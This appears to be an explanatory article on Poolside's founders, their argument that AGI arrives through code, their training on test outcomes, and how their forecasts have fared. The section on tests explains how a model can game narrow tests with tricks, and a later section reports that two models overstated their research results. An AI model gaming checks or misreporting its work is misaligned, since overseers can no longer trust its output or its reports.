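# Jason Warner and Eiso Kant of Poolside on AGI timelines and the future of AI

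## The founders, their company and the argument that AGI comes through software

Jason Warner and Eiso Kant are software executives who founded the AI company Poolside in 2023. They planned to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) by building models that write software and later extending those models to other work. Kant uses AGI to mean AI that matches people at everything they consider economically valuable, though he calls the term poorly defined. In interviews, talks and posts, both men have since predicted when such systems will arrive and how they will affect jobs, and have said who should control them. Most of those views rest on their belief that AGI will come through software.

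Warner had been chief technology officer of GitHub, the site where programmers store and share their work. Kant had run a startup called Sourced, which failed. He recalls in Latent Space's *Inside the Model Factory*, a podcast interview of July 2026, that in 2015 he read an essay by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about neural networks that produce text one letter at a time. He then switched Sourced to making such networks write code. About 40 people worked on the problem until the end of 2019 and spent $12 million of investors' money. Kant thinks they were on the right track and should have kept making their models bigger. While at GitHub, Warner offered to buy Sourced, but Kant turned him down. Kant calls ChatGPT a vindication, and it drew him back to the subject, this time with Warner as his partner.

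Their current titles are less clear. Warner signed *Poolside's journey to AGI*, the founding statement that Kant dates to April 2023, as chief executive, and Kant signed it as chief technology officer. The investor Nathan Benaich still introduced Kant as chief technology officer in *There is no scaling wall* in November 2024. Latent Space called him co-CEO in July 2026, and TNW's *Nvidia pays Poolside $6bn to license its model factory* called him chief executive a month later. Kant most likely became co-chief executive alongside Warner. TNW counts three founders and reports that all of them are staying.

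### From the $500 million round to the Nvidia deal

Poolside raised $500 million in October 2024. Kant says most investor meetings at the time were still taken up with explaining that language models would keep improving. Around then, the company grew from 1,500 GPUs, the chips that train models, to 10,000. It also planned Project Horizon, a data-center campus in Texas, and in late 2025 it sought another $2 billion. Reportify's *Jensen Huang's Nvidia Drops Up To $1B On Poolside*, citing Bloomberg, reported a $12 billion valuation and more than $1 billion in commitments.

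The round failed. The founders later told their investors that they had six weeks to fund a cluster of 40,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, due online in January 2026, and lost it when they missed the deadline.

Poolside kept training models with the resources it had. In the spring of 2026 it introduced Laguna M.1, with 225.8 billion parameters, and Laguna XS.2, with 33.4 billion. It released XS.2 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. Laguna S 2.1 followed in July, eight weeks after its training began. It has 118 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active at a time. Kant told Latent Space that it beat models two or three times its size but conceded that the best closed models were still ahead.

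In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive license to the Model Factory, Poolside's internal software for building, training and testing models. It also offered jobs to 109 Poolside employees and invested $1 billion in what remained of the company. A month earlier Kant had said that research and engineering together had fewer than 115 people, so the number of offers was close to the size of the whole technical team. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Kwon (2026) reports in *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* that about 100 engineers are joining the work on Nemotron, Nvidia's own open-weight models.

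The founders explained the change of course in a letter to investors, which TNW quotes. They believed that 10,000 to 20,000 of the lost chips would have been enough to rival the best models of the day. The next year's best would need a cluster more than ten times larger, and data-center space was as hard to find as capital. They were writing to people whom Poolside plans to pay the $6 billion by the end of 2027, and they blamed the company's size, not its method. They were probably right not to blame the method. Poolside never ran it at the scale of its largest rivals, so the retreat is little evidence of whether code leads to AGI.

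The founders write that they are "not ready to share the updated vision" for what comes next, but their letter points towards AI for scientific discovery. Poolside Infrastructure Company, which Poolside spun out in January 2026, is building a 1.2-gigawatt data center in Texas.

### Why start with code

The founding statement gives a short version of the argument. Anyone who builds a large software system needs a model of the world, has to plan and reason, and has to weigh alternatives. Warner and Kant take these abilities to make up much of human intelligence, and they conclude that a machine that masters software has the base for everything else. They set out three steps:

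1. Help developers by building the most capable AI for software development.
2. Let anyone build software, with the AI leading and the person assisting.
3. Generalize these capabilities to all other fields.

The statement doesn't explain why the third step should follow from the first two. Kant gave more of the reasoning in his conversation with Benaich, starting with a gap in the training data. Language models learn mostly from the web, which, in Kant's phrase, "is an output product". It is full of finished programs and answers but holds much less of the work that led to them, such as false starts, documentation somebody looked up, and ideas that failed on the second try. A person can pick up a way of thinking from a handful of worked examples, but current models learn far less efficiently. They need an enormous number of examples, and nobody has written that many down.

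Code offers a way to generate training examples, because a computer can run a program and check the result. Kant calls anything that can settle whether an answer is right an "oracle of truth". His main example is AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from the AI lab DeepMind. AlphaGo first learned from games that people had played. When those ran out, it played against itself, which worked because the rules of Go decide who has won. Software is much closer to Go than to driving, which Kant puts at the other end of the scale. No simulator captures the street well enough, so a company has to put a great many cars on the road and record what happens.

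A model can attempt a programming task many times, writing out its thinking as it goes, and the computer can sort the attempts that worked from those that didn't. The sorted attempts are synthetic data, or training data generated by a model, and they contain the intermediate reasoning that the web leaves out. There is also plenty of code to start from, as Kant estimates that the web holds about as much usable code as usable English.

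Kant suggests two ways that a model's skill at programming could extend to the rest of the economy. The reasoning it learns on code may carry over to other subjects. Or, because much other work can be written as code, the model can do that work by writing a program.

The second route has gained support since 2024. Kant told Latent Space that Laguna S often writes itself a short script, with loops and conditions, where older systems would choose from a set of ready-made tools. But running a script doesn't establish whether the work was any good. A program can fill in a tax return, for example, but no test suite can determine whether the client should have taken the deduction. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) limits its claim to "structured problems", calling code the most general medium for expressing and verifying their solutions.

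### How the training signal works

Poolside calls the method reinforcement learning from code execution feedback. In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a reward, and becomes more likely to do whatever earned the reward. Kant says that in 2023 he had to argue for it as the main driver of progress in language models. By 2026 he described it as far from novel, since the whole industry had taken it up.

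The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes how Poolside makes many of the tasks from commits, which are recorded changes to a project and often include tests that check the change. Poolside's software rewinds the project to just before a commit and prompts the model to make the change without seeing the tests. Poolside keeps a task only if the programmer's original solution passes the tests and an empty solution fails them. This and other filters reduce about 236,000 commits to between 30,000 and 60,000 tasks.

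The model then works on a task inside a sealed container, with the same tools that Poolside's customers use. At the end, the project's tests run, and the model receives a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail. It receives small penalties for malformed commands and for giving up too early, but it can earn a positive reward only by passing the tests.

The model learns from how each attempt compares with others at the same task. Suppose it makes eight attempts and two pass, so the average reward is 2/8, or 0.25. Each passing attempt scores 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failing attempt scores 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. Training then makes the tokens (words and fragments of words) in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely, in proportion to the scores. Each success therefore has a larger effect than each failure, because successes are rarer. If six of the eight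 had passed, the scores would be +0.25 and −0.75, and each failure would have the larger effect.

Poolside's scheme differs slightly from this generic one. It compares each attempt with the average of the *other* attempts and gives longer attempts more weight in that average. If two of eight equally long attempts pass, each passing attempt is compared with seven others that include one pass, so it scores 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86. Each failing attempt is compared with seven that include two passes, so it scores −2/7, or about −0.29. Both are the generic scores multiplied by 8/7.

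The model learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, because every score is zero. Poolside drops such tasks and samples the rest in proportion to how often the model fails them.

This limits the "at scale" part of the argument. Poolside can generate as many attempts as it can pay for, but it has a finite number of tasks of the right difficulty. Kant told Latent Space that the shortage limits how many GPUs he can usefully put on reinforcement learning, and that the time it takes had become his biggest bottleneck. He also said he was not sure that the path to AGI is just more training environments. Poolside has spent years looking for ways to make a model reason while it reads the ordinary web, which would relieve the shortage. If that research succeeds, code becomes less central to the argument, because Poolside started with code for its checkable tasks.

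### Passing tests and being right

The approach depends on tests, which are a proxy for correctness. Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts any list, and the tests check three lists. A model that guesses which three can write a function that returns the right answers for those lists only. It receives the same reward as a model that wrote a real sorting function, so training reinforces the trick as strongly as it would the skill.

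Hiding the tests makes that trick harder, and checking that an empty solution fails removes tasks whose tests don't cover the change. But Poolside checks only the programmer's solution and an empty one, and almost everything a model writes is different from both. Narrow tests can let a wrong solution pass, and a correct solution can fail because it uses different names from the original or handles some case in another reasonable way.

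Noisy tests can still train a model well. Training compares attempts, so the tests only need to favor better attempts more often than worse ones, and accidental errors partly cancel over thousands of tasks. Deliberate shortcuts do not cancel, because a trick that reliably passes the tests is rewarded every time. More capable models are also better at finding such tricks, so the problem gets worse as training makes the model more capable.

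Kant also told Benaich that verification would show which steps of reasoning had been correct, but in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, one verdict at the end of an attempt applies to every token in it, apart from small penalties for commands that produce errors. A bad inference that did no harm gets the same credit as the good one that solved the problem. Repetition should correct much of this, since bad steps turn up more often in attempts that fail. It will do less for planning and the weighing of alternatives, the qualities the founding statement emphasized most, because the tests run as soon as the attempt is over and those qualities show up in whether a system is still easy to change three years later.

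Peng Ming, one of Poolside's heads of applied research, wrote to Kant that Laguna S seemed to have improved more through changed behavior than through added intelligence. It checked more, assumed less and did not declare success early, he wrote. A model that had mostly learned to cheat would not behave that way. But this is a developer's impression of his own model, not a measurement of how often it cheats on tests.

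### Whether the skill carries over

In November 2024 Kant called it an open-ended question whether skills transfer beyond code. He suspected that they did, pointed to early research in support, and said Poolside would gather more data during 2025. By July 2026 he no longer expressed doubt, telling Latent Space that "the skills transfer, they generalize." He said Laguna S was good at long research tasks, which Poolside had never trained it to do, and had done well in first runs of LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning. His claim about research tasks rests on his own judgment from using the model. Poolside was not publishing the LegalBench result because it had not had time to check it properly.

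Poolside's published results are less encouraging. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes an experiment in which Poolside trained a small, 3-billion-parameter model on a data mixture tuned mainly for coding and mathematics, then compared the result with an earlier mixture chosen by hand. Scores rose by 43% on one standard coding test, 41% on grade-school mathematics and 5% on a broad exam of general knowledge. Scores on four common-sense tests all fell, one by 6.8% and the others by less than 1.5%. A mixture with more code has less room for other data, which explains these small losses. Still, if learning to code greatly improved general reasoning, common-sense tests are one place where a gain should appear.

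A comparison with other companies' models points to the same conclusion. Raw code and synthetic or code-related text made up 56% of the initial training data for Poolside's Laguna XS.2. The table compares the model, before any reinforcement learning, with three open-weight models of similar size.

| Test | Laguna XS.2 | Qwen3.5 | Nemotron 3 Nano | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 29.3 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 18.1 |
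| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 80.9 | 86.3 | 79.1 | 76.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard general exam) | 53.0 | 62.5 | 65.1 | 47.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 58.8 | 60.0 | 82.9 | 38.9 |

Laguna leads on coding but lands in the middle on everything else, including mathematics, the subject closest to code. The four companies used different data and training methods, so the table cannot isolate the effect of code. It does rule out the simplest version of the founders' claim, that a model that is better at coding is also better at thinking in general.

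Poolside's later training stages are also evidence against that version, because other skills would not need so much protection if they came with learning to code. When its engineers fine-tune a model on coding work, they reserve about 22% of the material for other kinds of tasks, to keep the model from forgetting how to do them. They also found that reinforcement learning tended to make models stop following standing instructions unless they had explicitly trained the models to follow them. Before they fixed this, models broke such an instruction on more than half of the coding tasks and received no reward for those attempts.

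None of this tests the claim directly. A direct test would be to train only one of two copies of a model with reinforcement learning on code, then compare the two on legal or medical work. The four benchmarks Poolside chose for its finished Laguna models all concern software engineering or work in a terminal.

Kant's position in 2026 is also narrower than the one in the founding statement. He separates how a model works from what it knows. He expects persistence, checking and backing out of mistakes to transfer to other fields, and he thinks most office work depends on them more than on brilliance. Poolside would have to add medical and legal knowledge field by field, once its models had caught up on code. This is easier to believe than the original claim, but it makes step three a much larger task, with a long program of data work in each new field.

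In the investor letter, the founders narrow the claim again. They divide valuable problems into those limited by intelligence, such as software and accounting, and those limited by experiment, such as curing cancer. They write that even 100,000 of the world's brightest minds would probably fail at the second kind without results from real experiments. The division applies Kant's earlier contrast between Go and driving to the company's future. TNW reports that the founders expect software to become a low-margin commodity and the lasting value to lie in the experiments, where answers can't be checked by running code.

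## When they expected human-level AI, and how the forecasts have fared

In April 2023 Warner and Kant expected AI to match people at everything "in our life-time". By mid-2025 both were talking about three years. Kant made most of the forecasts, usually in interviews, and gave intervals instead of dates. The table gives the date each forecast implies, counting from when it was made.

| When | Who | Which work | Wording or figure | Implied date |
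|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Both | "anything and everything" | "in our life-time" | None |
| November 2024 | Kant | All of human intelligence | "a decade plus" | Late 2034 or after |
| December 14, 2024 | Kant | Software development | Gap almost entirely closed in 10 years | December 2034 |
| January 2025 | Kant | "all knowledge work" | 18 months if optimistic, 36 if pessimistic | July 2026 to January 2028 |
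| April 2025 | Kant | Knowledge work | 18 to 36 months | October 2026 to April 2028 |
| May 7, 2025 | Warner | A person's "information work" | Possible within three years | May 2028 |
| Mid-2025 | Kant | Most knowledge work behind a screen | Within 36 months | Mid-2028 |
| November 2025 | Kant | Tasks that take agents days | "in the coming years" | None |
| July 2026 | Kant | AGI | Still racing towards it | None |

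Some of these rows have better evidence than others. The founding statement is Warner and Kant's own text. Transcripts record what Kant told Benaich in November 2024, the World Policy Conference (2024) that December, and the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2025. The April figure comes from the episode summary in Metacast's *Eiso Kant (CTO poolside)* (2025). The mid-2025 figure comes from an account of Kant's RAAIS conference talk in Air Street Press, the organizer's publication. Pringle (2025), in *Every young worker can have an ‘infinitely patient, senior’ leader*, quotes Warner's definition of AGI but paraphrases his three-year forecast.

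Kant repeated his 36-month forecast over about half a year, which moved the implied date from January 2028 to the middle of 2028. A forecast renewed every few months can't be tested, but half a year is too short to establish a habit, and he gave no new interval after mid-2025. In *AGI*, a conference talk that November, Kant and Warner (2025) spoke only of the "awkward teenage years ahead of AGI". In July 2026 Kant told Latent Space that he was racing to AGI but didn't say when he expected to reach it. His most precise forecast in that interview concerned a smaller change, that within 12 months developers would no longer put 20 to 40 ready-made tools in a model's instructions.

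### How ten years became three

The founders probably originally expected human-level AI in less than a lifetime. Kant recalled at Davos that when ChatGPT drew the two men back to the subject, they "thought it was 10 years". In mid-December 2024 he still thought it was about 10 years away. Within six weeks he had cut his estimate to three years at most.

Some of the difference comes from scope, because Kant's definition of AGI covers all economically valuable work, including manual work. At Davos he predicted that a robotic surgeon patients would trust over a human was 10 to 30 years away. He could consistently expect AI to be able to do screen work within three years but take more than a decade to do everything else.

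Kant's forecasts for software are harder to reconcile, and he most likely changed his mind. Software is screen work, and he has always expected AI to master it first. In December he gave it ten years, but in January he gave all knowledge work no more than three. Although anything that happens within three years also happens within ten, Kant was telling his December audience that most people underestimate AI, so he had no reason to say ten years if he meant three.

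He explained this briefly at Davos, saying that Poolside and several other companies had "converged on the same point where we can see massive acceleration" and that industry leaders had found their own timelines "compressed massively". He did not say which results had persuaded them.

Reasoning models are the most likely cause. OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, six days after Kant's conference talk, and the references for his April podcast include o3's result on the ARC Prize, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorization. In the week of the Davos meeting, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning without prior training on worked examples. Kant later called it the first public demonstration of something Poolside had been researching for years. Both models relied on reinforcement learning, the method he had bet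 the company on, so he had better reason than most to take them as a sign that progress would speed up.

Kant also has a financial interest in a short timeline, because Poolside needs to raise billions of dollars. That interest doesn't explain why his forecast changed, since he already had it in December, when he said ten years.

He qualified the forecast, telling the World Economic Forum that the probability was extremely high but not yet a certainty. He also said that people in AI should not be "yelling bomb in a theatre every year" about AGI. He said he had not spent the previous years announcing that it was 12 months away, and his earlier public forecasts support this.

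### What the January 2025 forecast requires

The January 2025 forecast is the best to score because a transcript records it and its deadlines are the earliest. Its optimistic date, July 2026, has passed. By early December 2026, more than 22 months had passed since the forecast, and about 13 remained before its pessimistic date, January 2028.

Kant's own account in July 2026 shows that the optimistic case had not come true. He told Latent Space that agents at Poolside were writing the code, launching training jobs, evaluating the results and making changes. He saw this as the first signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. But he added, "We're still coming up with the ideas", and said people were still helping with the debugging. He also described accounting, legal work and coding as still to be solved. Research at an AI company is knowledge work, so AI could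 not yet match people across all knowledge work.

How to judge the pessimistic end of Kant's forecast depends on which version is used. He began the Davos interview with "all knowledge work" and later reduced it to "a lot of knowledge work". The first version is wrong if AI falls short in a single field, while the second could still be right if AI fell short in a dozen.

He was also inconsistent about how good the AI has to be. At one point in the Davos interview he described AI that would match the very best software developers, lawyers and accountants, a standard most people in those professions could not meet. Warner set a lower standard in May 2025, when he defined AGI as AI that can do "the equivalent information work for a person", counting the software around the model as part of the AI. He said this did not have to mean replacing anyone. His definition also excludes physical work,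 so his forecast of "AGI" in three years is a weaker claim than Kant's forecast of "all knowledge work" in 36 months.

### Testing the forecast on code

The best-known measure of AI progress in software is the time horizon, developed by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs an agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours.

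That doesn't mean it can replace a day of someone's work, because it fails the other half of the time, and METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much office work lacks. The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading* describes Beth Barnes and David Rein, who built the chart of these horizons, as more careful than anyone about how to read it.

By December 2026 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This does not directly confirm the forecast Kant made in November 2025, when he said that he and Warner had agents working for hours and that tasks lasting days would follow. Kant was counting the time the agent spends, whereas METR counts the time a person would need. An agent can finish a person's day of work in an hour or run all night on a small bug, so the person's time is the better guide to capability. By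 that measure, agents have improved a lot in a year.

FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, is a stricter test. It grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would accept them into the project. Maintainers reject plenty of code that works, for example because it is hard to read or changes more than it needed to. The benchmark therefore covers some of what Poolside's own training signal misses. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published in November 2026, reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison.

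Maintainers also send back changes from experienced colleagues, so even a good developer would score below 100%, and a score of 49.1% doesn't put the model halfway to human level. But a team that merged the model's work without reading it would take in a lot of code it didn't want.

By Warner's standard, human-level AI has largely arrived in software, because it can do much of a developer's work if somebody checks the result. It has not reached Kant's standard, which is the most capable developer, whose colleagues rarely have to reject the work. Kant's ten-year forecast, made in December 2024, now looks too cautious, since eight years remain and the remaining gap is mostly in reliability and judgment.

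### Testing it on research

AI research is also done on a computer, but it is harder to specify than a change to a program. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Epoch AI scored each model by the percentage of the human method's gain that its own method achieved. If the human method added ten points to a result, a method that added five would score 50%.

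GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results, which matters for office work because managers who delegate a task need to be able to trust the report they get back. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already learned the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it.

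The comparison is demanding because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and most human researchers with the same budget would not have found it either. The study is good evidence that those two models fell short of the best researchers, but it does not establish how they compare with ordinary ones. It also covers only one problem, and AI developers had already replaced both models by the time it appeared.

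By January 2028, AI will probably be able to do "a lot of knowledge work" at the level of a competent employee whose work someone reviews, and it may be able to already. Theforecast will probably fail if it means "all knowledge work" at the level of the best people in each field, because falling short in a single field, such as research, would make it false. But thirteen months is a long time at the current pace of progress, and the models Epoch AI tested are a poor guide to those of late 2027.

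### Which labs would survive

Kant also told Benaich in November 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had reached escape velocity. He said any lab that had not caught up with them in 12 to 18 months, including Poolside, "won't survive". That put the deadline between November 2025 and May 2026.

He exempted six technology companies that could keep competing on their own resources: ByteDance, Meta, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple. The warning applied to the tier below, where he placed Poolside, Cohere, Mistral, Magic and Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence. He did not count other Chinese labs. His reasoning was mostly about computing power. Poolside had 10,000 GPUs, while xAI was training on 100,000.

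The forecast was wrong as a rule for the whole field. In July 2026, two months after the last possible deadline, Kant said Poolside was not at the frontier, yet it was about to release its strongest model so far. Mistral was also still producing models. Thinking Machines, a newer lab that was not on Kant's list, released a model with about a trillion parameters on the day of his Latent Space interview. One of the hosts guessed the world might have room for about 20 such companies. Kant wanted 100 and was urging researchers to leave their jobs and start competitors.

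He had underestimated how long investors would keep funding second-place companies. In July 2026 he said that people who believed in AGI had split over whether a handful of companies would own the market, and that fewer of them thought so than at the start of the year. He had also told Benaich that a large enough improvement in learning methods could change everything overnight. He made the same exception in June 2025, when the founders argued that the players in the race were pretty much set. Konrad (2025), in *'Alien Intelligence'*, quotes him as saying, "It only takes one breakthrough to turn the tables on everyone."

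The forecast was much closer to right for Poolside itself. About three months after the deadline, Nvidia licensed Poolside's main software and offered jobs to most of its technical staff. Kant had also named the cause correctly, as Poolside was still training on about 10,000 H200 chips in July 2026, the same number as in November 2024. Warner had told the November 2025 conference that Poolside's next model would join the leading tier very early in 2026, but the founders were counting on the GB300 cluster that the company then lost.

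### Smaller models that reason

In November 2024, Kant said he was 75% confident that within two to four years, models would do very complex reasoning while storing fewer facts in their parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). That window runs from November 2026 to November 2028.

The best models of the time had one to two trillion parameters, and people used them both to reason and to look things up. Kant expected these two uses to separate. A model could look up facts with tools, as a person uses Google, and its developers could keep unneeded knowledge out of the training data or prune it afterwards. He doubted that models with human-level intelligence would need trillions of parameters in the long run. He suggested the right number was probably closer to the 80 to 100 billion neurons in a brain, though he was wary of the comparison.

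He was right to be wary, because a parameter sets the strength of a connection, so its nearest biological counterpart is a synapse, the junction between two neurons. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, about a thousand times its number of neurons. If the analogy is any guide, it supports models far larger than today's.

Poolside's own work is better evidence. Laguna S runs on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer from Nvidia, at 30 to 40 tokens a second. Kant told Latent Space that the model had independently solved problem 397 from the list of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. One of the hosts pointed to models with only three or four billion parameters that reason at length. A small model could therefore do complex reasoning before the start of the period Kant had forecast, though the strongest models were still larger.

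But Kant's explanation for Laguna S differs from the one he had predicted. He credits its working habits, such as persistence, which came from the later stages of training. None of these habits requires a model to know fewer facts. Confirming the rest of his forecast would require comparing how Laguna S and an older model that reasons equally well answer factual questions without tools. If Kant is right, Laguna S should do worse.

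In July 2026 he suggested that, for knowledge work, models larger than one, five or ten trillion parameters might not be worth their cost. That is 10 to 100 times his brain-sized figure, but he presented it as good news because he had previously thought the largest models would have to grow by another two or three orders of magnitude. The two estimates can both be right if the smaller one describes what may eventually be enough and the larger one describes what is worth paying for with current methods. Anyone planning a data center in 2026 would still have to use the larger estimate.

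## What automated coding would do to work and the economy

Warner and Kant both divide the automation of programming into a period when people lead and AI assists, and a later one when those roles reverse. Warner gave the fuller account on a Penn State podcast in August 2024. For most of the history of software, people wrote every line. GitHub Copilot, which began while Warner was at GitHub, completed code as developers typed, saving them a few seconds at a time. Later assistants saved minutes or tens of minutes, but developers still directed the work.

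In the AI-led stage, the model does most of the work, while the developer says what to build and decides whether the result is good enough. Warner expects people who aren't developers to eventually fill that role too. Newcomer's *Software as the Shortcut to AGI* (2025) summarizes a similar forecast from Kant, in which a thin layer of agents sits on top of the code editor and other agents work "headless", without an editor.

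Both men expect this to produce far more software. Warner said the number of people who can create it would rise from 100 million to billions, mostly making simple programs. He also expected "ephemeral" software, which a model writes for a single purpose, such as passing data between two systems, and then discards. The show notes of Chain of Thought, a podcast they appeared on together, credit both with forecasting that the "surface area of software" will grow a thousandfold, but don't define the term or give a date.

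Kant's figures for current productivity gains are more modest. In an interview with the World Economic Forum at Davos in January 2025, he said AI was raising developers' productivity by 15 to 30%. Elsewhere in the interview he said 10 to 30%, and 10 or 15% where AI was only slightly useful. He cited no measurements for these figures. He said the gains would become "orders of magnitude larger" in the coming years. If a gain of 15 to 30% grew tenfold, each developer would produce 2.5 to 4 times as much as without AI, and if it grew a hundredfold, 16 to 31 times as much.

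He also expected that within three years AI would free up the time office workers spend on spreadsheets, email, code and even video calls. He didn't say whether that meant a shorter working day, different work or fewer jobs.

### What would be left for people

Warner is more reassuring than Kant. He told Penn State that developers would never go away, though their work would change drastically. They would still need basic knowledge, but their value would lie in "judgment, taste and discernment", because somebody has to decide whether the AI's work is good enough. He was less hopeful about people whose job is to click through another company's business software, and about developers who refuse to use AI.

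In May 2025 Warner was also optimistic about beginners. Pringle quotes him describing AI as an "infinitely patient senior person" sitting beside each new employee. A beginner could ask it what a codebase is for, where to start reading, and why it was built that way. Warner said companies could use AI either to magnify their workforce or to cut it, and he preferred the former because it offered more growth.

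Kant is less sure what people will do. At Davos he asked what our role becomes once AI is better than us at the tasks we give it, and his answers were mostly about work that people value because a person does it. Patients may trust a robotic surgeon but will still want a human nurse. Computers play better chess than Magnus Carlsen, but people still watch Carlsen. The chess example is not very comforting, since millions of people play chess and very few earn a living from it.

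Warner and Kant have different standards for AGI, and the difference matters for how long developers will stay useful. The developer Warner describes remains useful as long as AI falls short in judgment. If AI matches the best developers, as Kant forecast, it will have excellent judgment too, and the skills Warner tells people to develop will not protect them for long.

Kant acknowledged that past industrial revolutions had left many people behind, and said this technology would affect more people at once. He said society would have to rethink what makes a person economically valuable, how people find purpose, and "what does capitalism to some extent even look like?" He wanted the public and governments to help answer these questions, not just business leaders.

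In these interviews, both founders gave advice to individuals, and neither proposed a policy such as a tax, an income guarantee or a retraining program. Kant told people to spend time with AI and watch it improve. Warner told technology workers to become faster and better with it than the person next to them, which can't work for everyone.

### What intelligence would cost

Kant had set out the economics two months before Davos, in his conversation with Benaich. Today a company or government that wants to solve a problem puts people on it. Once machines match human intelligence, it could use computers instead, and the only bottleneck would be computing power. We can estimate how much computing power it takes to solve some problems, such as a known type of equation, but not others, such as curing cancer.

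Society would therefore have to divide computing power among unsolved problems, much as it now divides researchers and venture capital. Kant rejected the idea that AGI would solve everything overnight, because even a very capable system would have to explore, and exploration would use scarce computing power. He expected the scarcity to last for decades. In the long run, the costs that matter would be energy first and then chips, and people could "start dreaming of a utopian world" only when both were close to free.

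The argument about scarcity is sound, but computing power would not be the only bottleneck. The founders later acknowledged in their letter to investors that curing cancer also takes experiments, and cheaper computing doesn't make a clinical trial run faster. The same problem applies to the abundance Kant described at Davos. He hoped to drive down the cost of housing, education and health care, but much of what people pay for in those fields is land, building work and personal care.

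Kant also told Benaich that nobody would pay more for machine intelligence than its work was worth, just as he wouldn't pay someone $1,000 to do his dishes. He said AI companies were losing money because they were racing one another, and that prices would eventually cover costs. He thought Amazon, Google and Microsoft could best afford low margins because they own so much of the hardware and data centers. He did not discuss how this would affect wages. If a computer can do a task for $5, few employers will pay a person $50 to do it, and more of the income will go to whoever owns the computer.

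### One company's attempt to double its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests (accepted code changes). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools, so its results are closer to a best case than an average one.

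Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, the tenth month after the order. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. In their main estimate, AI raised output by 46%. Two other methods gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate the gain because it grows with use.

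The 46% gain is larger than anything Kant reported at Davos, but nowhere near orders of magnitude larger. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in projects created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, too little to distinguish from no effect. This difference matters for the banks and other large enterprises that Poolside sells to, many of which have decades of old code.

Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level. Spending per pull request therefore rose about twelvefold. The monthly spending is still small compared with a developer's salary, but its growth supports Kant's view that computing power becomes a budget that someone has to allocate.

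The larger burden fell on code reviewers. The company's total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. Maintainers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

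Warner was right that judgment would become the scarce skill, but the company didn't use much more of it. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved without comment about twice as many as before. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but not against a gradual one.

### Code written and software released

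A thousandfold increase in software requires more than fast coding, because people also have to review programs, release them and find uses for them. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain remains after each stage. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives output after adoption as a multiple of what it would have been without the tool.

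| Stage | Output with AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Without fully autonomous agents, coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 140% and releases by 30%. This is a fairer comparison than the usual summary, which includes those agents and slightly exaggerates the gap by putting the rise in commits at 180%. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, which can't release software themselves.

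Demirer and colleagues explain the loss by human work at the later stages. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other, and 0.25 is low. Suppose that code (*C*) and human effort (*H*) both start at 1 and have equal weight. Then:

output = (½ × *C*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

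Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Unlimited code raises it by only 26%, because the first term shrinks to zero and human effort sets the limit. The equal weights are illustrative, but the gain would have a ceiling with other weights too. For unlimited code to raise output a thousandfold, the weight on human effort would have to be one billionth. In practice, a gain that large would require AI to take over the later stages as well.

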